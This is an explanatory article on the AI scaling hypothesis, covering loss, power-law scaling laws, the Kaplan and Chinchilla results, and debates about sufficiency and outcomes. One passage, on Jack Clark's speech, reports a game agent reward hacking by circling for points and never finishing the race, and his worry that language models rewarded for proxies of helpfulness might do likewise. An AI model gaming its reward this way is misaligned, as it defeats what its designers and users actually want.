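# The scaling hypothesis in AI and what it implies about the outcome of more capable systems

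## How AI models are trained and measured, and where the scaling idea came from

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data it learns from, and the computation used to train it. The strong form includes the further claim that scaling up existing methods is enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work people do. The hypothesis mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents.

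### Networks, tokens and loss

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and an offset, and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule turns negative sums into zero, so a unit with two inputs computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The weights w and the offset b are parameters, and the number of parameters in the whole network, N, is the model's size. The parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them in steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error, uses backpropagation to calculate how the error depends on each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

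A language model does this with text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens is the usual measure of the amount of data, D. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Its loss measures how bad those predictions are. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, gives the standard formula, which for a text of T words reads

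L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

In words: take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two cases show the scale:

- right next word given probability 0.5: loss = −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats
- right next word given probability 0.25: loss = −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats

Every halving of the probability therefore adds 0.69 nats to the loss. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and the part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports a perplexity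 of 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3 on a standard collection of older text, where its predecessor GPT-2 had scored 35.8. This is equivalent to the loss falling from 3.58 to 3.02 nats per word.

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) needed to train or run a model. It grows with both the model's size and the number of tokens it processes, so developers treat it as the overall budget.

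Few people care about loss for its own sake, so researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers, to find out what a model can do. In LAMBADA, for example, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret than loss in nats, but they are also easier to distort, because the training text may contain the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug let some through and a second training run would have cost too much. They later checked the effect of the remaining overlaps, judged it minimal on most of their tests, and marked or dropped the datasets where it might have inflated the results.

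### From pretraining to use

In the next-token stage, called pretraining, the model trains on a large amount of text and ends up with a compressed, imperfect copy of the patterns in it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes this copy as a "shadow" of the data's distribution. A pretrained model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions.

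Developers therefore train it further, usually first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. *LLM Training Demystified* (2026), a developer's guide, attributes the breadth of a model's knowledge to pretraining, and its style, obedience to instructions and refusals to the later stages. It also cites a case where users preferred a model with about a hundredth as many parameters as its rival because of this later training.

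Inference is the use of the finished model. Ordinarily the parameters no longer change, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, using some compute for each. A developer can also use more compute during inference by letting the model reason at length before it answers.

Developers can now add computation in three places, but the curves that first made the scaling hypothesis plausible concern only pretraining. According to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws* (2026), the easiest gains, which came from training larger models on web text, are exhausted, and progress is moving to better data, later training stages and inference. The claim that "scaling works" may therefore mean something different in 2026 than it did in 2020.

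### Forecasts from hardware

The idea that hardware is the main limit on machine intelligence is much older than language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that computers were about a million times too weak to match intelligent nervous systems, and that electronics could close the gap in ten years.

Two decades later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, derived the estimate from the retina, nervous tissue whose function is fairly well understood. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching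 it would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected the price of computing to fall enough for cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

Moravec used the same reasoning to explain the field's disappointing record. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed near 1 MIPS. Chess was the exception, because manufacturers lent chess programmers their biggest machines. Chess programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

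In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his figure for the brain had risen from one trillion operations a second to 10 trillion and then to 100 trillion, while the expected date slid from the 1980s to about 2030. If computing power doubles every one or two years, a hundredfold error shifts the date by only about seven doublings, or roughly 7 to 13 years. A more serious problem is that a hardware forecast predicts when a sufficient machine will exist, but not whether anyone will know what to run on it. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, held that the computers of the 1970s were already good enough and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it was short two Newtons and three Einsteins.

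### ImageNet and the bitter lesson

In 2012, an annual image-recognition contest produced evidence that an old method, the neural network, may only have lacked resources. Entrants received about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection, and a program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. A neural network with 60 million parameters had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue) reports that training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), and that all the experiments suggested faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve the results.

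Backpropagation had been around since the 1980s, and many researchers had concluded that it could not train networks with many layers. According to the prologue, such networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". The prologue also reports that a leading conference had rejected a neural-network paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because the method gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The winning network's success depended on its design as well as its size. Its layers had built-in assumptions about pictures, such as that neighbouring pixels are related, and its type of unit made training several times faster.

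In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, turned cases like this into a general rule. He argued that researchers habitually plan as if the available computation were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as the only way to do better. This helps for a while and is satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, the hand-built knowledge gets in the way, and a cruder method that can use the extra computation overtakes it. His examples were chess, where deep search won; Go, which followed about twenty years later; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the vocal tract; and computer vision. In his view, search and learning are the two families of method that keep improving with computation.

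The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Sutton himself grants that modern vision networks keep convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and certain invariances, which leaves room for an objection because people built those in. His four histories were also selected after the fact. They support a claim about which kind of method tends to win over decades, but they do not establish that one particular method, predicting the next token, will keep improving until it amounts to general intelligence.

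### GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI came close to a direct test of that narrower claim. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, from May 2020, had nearly the same design but 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Gwern Branwen put the cost at roughly $5 million in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essay that made the idea widely known.

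GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt, the text that a user supplies at inference, which GPT-2 mostly could not do. In few-shot learning, as Brown and colleagues define it, the prompt contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model's parameters do not change. For example, a user might list English sentences with their French translations and end with an English sentence alone. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. The latter score beat a system that was trained specifically for such questions and could also look up documents. GPT-3 did worse than specialized systems on some other tests. It scored 29.9% against 36.6% on a set of questions that people had put to a search engine, and it did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from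 another.

GPT-3 also had far more training text than GPT-2, 570 gigabytes against 40 according to the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of size. The GPT-3 project itself offers a better comparison, because Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. Brown and colleagues warn against treating that average as a rigorous measure, but it is reasonable evidence that size by itself improved the ability to learn from a prompt. Participants in the workshop found it remarkable that enlargement alone had achieved this.

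### A minority view, and then an industry

Before these results, it was unfashionable to expect much from size alone. One reason for doubt was recent data from the LAMBADA benchmark. Critics observed that doubling model size between two successive record-holders had added 1.5 percentage points, and concluded that further expansion by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quote this verdict and answer it with GPT-3's score, 76% without examples against a previous best of 68%. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the previous record-holder, so it gained a little over two points per doubling. Larger models were still improving scores, though the gains required large increases in size.

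Cost was another reason. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) questioned whether using ever more data and computation was sustainable, and called it "a risky bet" to regard deep neural networks as the only way forward, given how differently brains work. Researchers also tended to prefer methods that embody an understanding of the problem, as Sutton had complained. Even Branwen, an enthusiast, had suspected before GPT-3 that the curves were beginning to bend.

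Opinion did not change at once. In mid-2022 Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. A large majority rejected the statement that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents also greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with the statement. The sample was only about 5% of the eligible researchers and leaned towards American academics. The statement is also very strong, so a person could reject it and still expect a great deal from scale. Narrow majorities of the same respondents regarded recent large-scale models as significant steps towards AGI.

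By 2026 the AI industry had adopted the idea as its working assumption. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported a 77% rise in capital spending in one year, driven largely by data centres for AI. Some people still disagree, now including some from within the industry. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (Transformer, 2026) describes researchers who left leading AI companies to build alternatives because they are convinced that human minds have some basic ingredient of intelligence that training on text cannot reproduce.

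Much of that argument is about how long the curves will continue. What the outcome will be if they do is a separate question, and people who accept the same curves have long disagreed about it. Moravec compared advancing computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills and cheerfully proposed that people build arks. In a survey by Michael and colleagues, large majorities of researchers expected their field's future effect on the world to be good, and a substantial minority thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A falling loss curve is compatible with both views.

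## What the scaling hypothesis claims and what it leaves open

"Scaling works" can mean at least four different things, and people on both sides of the argument often switch between them.

- The loss claim is that a model's loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow.
- The ability claim is that lower loss brings new and useful abilities.
- The sufficiency claim is that scaling existing methods is enough to reach AGI.
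- The outcome claim is that rising capability will, on balance, turn out well for people.

The loss claim is the narrowest of these and has the most direct support. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) limits the claim to one family of network designs, within which the final loss on unseen data depends predictably on compute, the amount of data and the size of the network. The relation is a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about the same factor. The limit matters because the curve for one design can't be used to predict the curve for another.

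Each claim can be true while the next is false. A model that memorizes more street addresses and legal boilerplate will predict web text better, but its users may never notice a difference. Abilities can also grow without adding up to general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the newsletter Big Technology in January 2026 that AGI would probably need one or two big innovations beyond scaling, in areas such as memory, long-term planning and continual learning (learning after training ends). A system could improve at programming every year and still forget each day's work by the next morning. A system that could do any intellectual work could do it for someone who wants to build a weapon, so the outcome claim could be false even if the sufficiency claim is true.

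The outcome claim does not depend on the sufficiency claim either. If scaling stalls well short of AGI, the tools it has produced by then might still do much more good than harm.

### Branwen's strong and weak hypotheses

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* starts from the observation that problems in small networks tend to disappear when the network, the data and the compute all grow. He calls this the "blessings of scale". Training becomes more stable, the network copes better with unfamiliar cases, and eventually it can pick up new tasks from examples, although nobody designed it to. For example, video game agents that train on hundreds of levels learn each level separately and do worse on others, while agents that train on thousands begin to manage levels they have never seen.

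Branwen suggests an explanation, though he notes researchers still debate the question. A large network can represent many different solutions to the same problem. For addition, it first learns a lookup table of memorized sums, because that is easiest. But web text contains too many sums for any table, and after enough training the procedure for adding becomes the simplest way to predict them all.

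The strong scaling hypothesis generalizes from this. It holds that once researchers have a scalable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly to different problems, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Branwen compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. His hypothesis combines the ability claim with the sufficiency claim. Summaries often omit its two conditions, that a scalable architecture already exists and that the data is varied and difficult enough to make shortcuts fail.

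Branwen contrasted this with a "weak scaling hypothesis", which he ascribed to DeepMind. On this view, researchers must find the right algorithms and in effect rebuild a mammalian brain module by module. Each module will be large and expensive, and can be scaled only after someone invents it. Once the modules exist, going from an artificial rat to an artificial human is mostly a matter of size. This was an outsider's reading of DeepMind in 2020, and DeepMind had not published a position under that name. Hassabis has since described a milder version, in which only one or two pieces are missing. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not through models built exactly like today's.

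### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the researchers behind GPT-3, had written down a similar idea in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he restated it to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), and said he still held it. The core is that clever new techniques matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot. He recalled listing seven:

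1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and distribution of the data, which needs to be broad
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or, in RL, reaching a goal
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable so that training does not break down

Size is a smaller part of the scaling hypothesis than the name suggests. Amodei's example was GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, which learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalized poorly to other kinds of text. The models began to generalize with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the web.

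Amodei also had game-playing and robotics in mind when he wrote the document, not just language models, and he now applies the hypothesis to RL, where he reports the same kind of steady gains that pretraining gave. If any objective that scales is part of the recipe, then adding RL to pretraining counts as more of the same, but a sceptic could call RL a new idea that pretraining turned out to need. With a hypothesis this broad, a proponent and a sceptic could see the same system reach AGI and still disagree about whether the sufficiency claim had been right.

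Patel, loosely citing Sutton, raised an objection with Amodei. A system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus purpose-built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet, so the industry may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei conceded that there is "a genuine puzzle" here, since models train on trillions of tokens and no person encounters trillions of words. He suggested that pretraining falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a model starts from random numbers while a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The analogy does not explain the difference. But Amodei guessed that the puzzle would not matter in practice, and it need not, because an inefficient method can still produce more capable systems as long as data and money hold out.

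When Amodei first saw the scaling results in 2019, he gave about even odds that scaling would lead to "a country of geniuses in a data center". By 2026 he put the odds of this happening within ten years at 90%. Most of his remaining doubt concerned disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

### Why predicting text might require understanding

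The best-known argument for why guessing the next word should lead to intelligence is in Branwen's essay. He follows an imaginary model through training and gives its loss in bits per character (one bit is 0.69 nats). The figures are illustrative, not measured. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings the loss down to about 5, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

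From there, improvements become tiny and hard to get. In Branwen's example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has no grasp of gendered pronouns and picks "he" or "she" at random incurs one bit of loss on that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, this adds only about 0.014 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the mistake. If a story has a character alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, the added loss is even smaller. Branwen put human performance at roughly 0.7 bits per character and the remaining gap between models and humans at more than 0.4. That gap had to include everything models still got wrong about causes, motives and common sense. He argued that a model would have to understand what it was reading to close it.

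Branwen called this argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him. Theorists already had several methods that could solve every problem in principle, given a computer larger than the universe, and text prediction might be another. Passages that reward reasoning might be so rare that learning from them would take more text than exists. The architecture might be incapable of abstraction, or the model might keep learning literal facts without ever learning anything deeper. Branwen found no way to repair the argument, but GPT-3's performance changed his mind. Even then, he knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted where the new abilities would appear, and he said he did not know what the next drop in loss would bring.

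The argument's logical weakness is that it applies only to perfect prediction, which may require understanding. Every real model predicts imperfectly, and the argument does not establish how much understanding goes with a given loss. Branwen used human performance as the marker, but later evidence has undermined that choice. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. The participants were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest.

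Part of that gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with the way software splits text into tokens, because the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In a second experiment, people gave odds on which of two candidate tokens was the real one, and they did worse than a small version of GPT-2. That result is less reliable, since people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues also rejected an earlier estimate of human perplexity, which other researchers had extrapolated from far outside the range of their data. Branwen had used that estimate when he guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's, and he calculated that closing the gap would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

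So small models were already better than people at predicting the next token, though they were plainly worse at writing a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues' explanation is that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from knowing an enormous number of facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could be an excellent predictor and still be poor at planning. Branwen now lists the result among the field's unsolved anomalies. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he writes that something is "clearly missing" from the simple story about pretraining, and wonders whether people predict better on the tokens that matter most. His original argument still supports the more modest conclusion that some of the remaining loss can be reduced only by something like reasoning, but it doesn't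 show that the next reduction will come from that part.

### What would count against each claim

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, ask whether any observation could prove the hypothesis wrong. Like Branwen, they distinguish a weak version from a strong one, but they mean something different by "weak". Their weak hypothesis is the loss claim, that test loss falls as a power law of compute. Their strong hypothesis is a form of the ability claim, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Branwen's weak hypothesis is about how people will get to AGI, and someone who holds it can fully accept the power law.

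On their account, the power-law version is falsifiable and dull. If loss stopped falling as compute grew, the hypothesis would be false, but nobody would care about the curve if it had no connection with what models can do. They consider the version about emerging abilities more important and unfalsifiable, because its supporters treat unpredictability as part of what "emergent" means. If nobody specifies which ability will appear or when, no absence can ever count as a failure. (Whether abilities really do appear suddenly is a separate dispute, partly about how researchers score the tests.)

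Intelligence is also hard to measure in language models. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists believe the tests measure something real. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no such basis for interpreting a language model's scores on human tests the same way, and they regard a reported IQ of 150 for OpenAI's GPT-4 as effectively meaningless. They add that a lack of good measures does not show a lack of intelligence.

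Their criticism succeeds against the version of the ability claim they define, but the claim can be made more specific. "Larger models will gain some new ability" is hardly testable because it names neither the ability nor the scale. Branwen's essay makes a more testable forecast. Judging by the graphs, he expected models to solve WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions about what a word refers to, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. This is the sort of advance prediction that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for. Even without a list of predicted abilities, there would be strong evidence against the ability claim if loss kept falling through several generations of models and none of them became more useful.

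Even the claim about loss needs to be more precise than they make it. They describe a power law with an exponent between −0.1 and −0.35 and say that test loss either fits it or does not. The compute curve that Branwen took from the GPT-3 results has an exponent of −0.048, so that condition, read literally, had already failed when they wrote. At that rate, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 10%. Nobody took this as a refutation, because the curve was still smooth, only shallower. A fair test would require specifying the design, the data, the exponent and the range of compute in advance, and then checking whether the loss departs from the line.

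A deadline makes a prediction easier to check, but only if someone runs the experiment. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen predicted that within two years the largest vision models would no longer be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to mislead a network. In a 2025 note, he called this "not yet proven" and added that researchers had abandoned the question, partly because they had turned to smaller models.

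The most telling evidence against the sufficiency claim would be an important ability, such as continual learning, that failed to improve through several large increases in scale and then improved with a new mechanism. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an existing method. Amodei has at least dated his forecasts. He expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years of February 2026. But even if he is right about 2035, that will not settle whether scaling existing methods is sufficient, because laboratories may by then have made the breakthroughs that Hassabis expects.

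The claim that more capable systems will lead to good outcomes is the hardest to test. A global catastrophe would refute it, but ten good years would not be enough to confirm it, because later systems would be more capable. The outcome will also depend on what governments, companies and users do, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about scaling itself.

### Two kinds of optimism

The word "optimist" can describe someone who is confident that AI will advance or someone who is confident that it will go well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used it in both senses in his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He defined technology pessimists as people who think AGI is impossible, and technology optimists as people who expect that it can be built, will be powerful and confusing, and may come soon. His definition of optimists therefore includes people who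 expect AGI to kill everyone.

Clark counted himself an optimist because he had watched new abilities emerge with more computation for ten years and saw no technical obstacle ahead. He has an obvious interest in this prediction, as he more or less acknowledged when he told the audience that the leading laboratories were putting tens of billions of dollars behind it. He was also optimistic about people's ability to align these systems, but he said that success was not certain and that he was "deeply afraid". He recalled that over the years he had often phoned Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right".

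He was afraid partly because AI systems had begun to write parts of the software used to train their successors, and because Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of recognizing its own situation. But his main illustration was from 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI and published a recording of an RL agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent was rewarded for points, and it kept circling to hit the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. This is called reward hacking, and a more skilful agent with the same reward would only have collected points faster.

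Clark told his audience that there was no difference between that boat and a language model whose training rewards something that merely correlates with being helpful. One game agent cannot establish this, and language models learn much about human intentions from text, which the boat never had. The boat does show that an agent can become skilled at earning a reward while completely failing to do what its designer wanted. Clark responded by urging the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and children, and publish what they know about misaligned systems.

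## How prediction error falls with parameters, data and compute

The loss claim concerns one kind of curve, the power law. If x stands for the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, and k and α are constants, a power law has the form

L = k / x^α.

Multiplying x by ten divides the loss by 10^α, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log k − α log x,

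which describes a straight line with slope −α. On ordinary axes the curve drops steeply and then seems to go flat, so an observer might conclude that progress has ended. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step is another multiplication, the decline is straight and easy to extend with a ruler. The exponents for language models are small, which makes improvement expensive. With α = 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much x, or about a million times.

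### The laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such lines to models they trained at OpenAI, with guidance from Amodei. The models were transformers, the network design behind the GPT series, and the text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Model size ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The researchers measured loss on text that they had kept out of training, and found a separate law for each resource when the other two were plentiful:

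| Limiting resource | Fitted law | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | loss falls by 5% |
| Data (tokens) | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | loss falls by 6% |
| Compute, spent optimally | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | loss falls by 3% |

(C here is in petaflop/s-days, units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.)

The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on the training text by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening of the curves at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

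For each training token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. The backward calculation that adjusts the parameters takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against data. Based on their fits, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they advised training a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

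Data has the larger exponent, so adding data reduces the loss faster than adding parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the advice. But because the error from limited data shrinks faster, data can grow more slowly than parameters and still keep the two sources of error in step. GPT-3 followed the advice and was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

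### Chinchilla and the twenty-to-one rule

Two years later, a team at DeepMind reached a different recommendation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of a budget in three ways. One was to train each size for four different durations and pick out the lowest loss at every level of compute. Another was to fix nine budgets and vary the model's size within each. The plot of loss against size is then a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones exhaust the budget before they have seen enough text, and its lowest point marks the best size. The remaining method was to fit a single formula to all the final losses:

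L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

E is the irreducible loss. The next term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Unlike the 2020 laws, the formula has a floor, so only the part of the loss above E can follow a power law.

All three methods indicated that size and data should grow at about the same rate, and the two that did not rely on the formula gave a best ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At the best split, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens must reduce the loss equally; otherwise, moving compute from one to the other would lower the loss. If α and β are equal, this condition fixes the ratio D/N at (B/A)^(1/α) for any compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that exponents of about 0.35 yield the ratio of 20 if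 B is about 2.85 times A.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the recommendation on a large model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new estimates put the best size for that compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of a large and varied text collection and a lower perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles (7.16 against Gopher's 7.75). It also did better on most benchmarks. More of the test passages may have leaked into Chinchilla's training text, which was over four times as large as Gopher's. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly altered tokenizer. These differences are unlikely to explain why a model a quarter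 of the size did better on almost every test. However, the experiment compared only two large models and tested none between them.

### A worked example

The formula shows where the improvement came from and what further improvement more compute would bring. The table applies it to Gopher, Chinchilla, and two hypothetical successors to Chinchilla. Each successor has √10 (about 3.16) times the size and training data of the model before it, which splits the extra compute evenly between the two.

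| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 × Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 × Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher's error came mostly from too little data. Chinchilla gave up 0.03 nats by being smaller and gained 0.09 from the extra text.

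Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.072 nats, and the second, which uses ten times as much compute, lowers it by 0.051. With the first increase, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. This gain is larger than it looks, because a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%, but a developer can't use the formula to predict what the model will be able to do as a result.

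### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. Developers usually reduce it gradually, and a model's loss improves as the adjustments become finer. Kaplan's team planned nearly all runs for the same length, about 130 billion tokens, and recorded losses along the way. After 20 billion tokens on such a schedule, the adjustments are still coarse, and the model's loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. These measurements therefore overstated the loss achievable in short runs, which distorted the estimate of how the best model size grows with compute. Most of the 2020 runs also used small models, many with under 100 million parameters, while most of the 2022 models had over 500 million. This difference matters because the relation between compute and loss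 is slightly curved.

The opening phase of training probably contributed too. Kaplan's team raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Under the rule of twenty tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than about 80 million parameters should have finished training before that increase ended.

Kaplan and colleagues also counted parameters differently. They left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the curves were cleaner without it. In one of their smaller networks, with 2 layers and a width of 128, that table holds about 16 times as many parameters as the rest of the network. In their 48-layer network, it adds about 5%. Leaving it out therefore reduces the measured size of small models by a much larger fraction than that of large ones, which changes the slope of the line.

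新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a sensational Chinese news article from July 2026, presents parameter counting as the mainstream explanation, then reports a harsher one from Diogo Almeida, who had worked on large models at OpenAI. He blames a plain bug in which every model got the same token budget, and a learning rate that shrank towards zero made the curves level off as if more data had stopped helping. Hoffmann and colleagues had published much of this diagnosis in 2022. The error led several companies to train very large models on about 300 billion tokens, when they could have built better ones for the same money.

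### The 2024 correction

The Chinchilla formula contained errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading each point's position and colour. Their fit of the same formula was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two problems in the 2022 paper. It rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because the formula raises the token count to that power. More seriously, its fitting program averaged the errors when it should have summed them, and so stopped before finding the best values. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault explains why the paper reported a range of just 0.454 to 0.455 for one key exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues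 calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the way DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. According to that formula, at Chinchilla's size, 1% more data would reduce error about 1.6 times as much as 1% more parameters, which would mean the model had too little data. In the corrected formula, the two reduce error by almost exactly the same amount, so the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter is about right.

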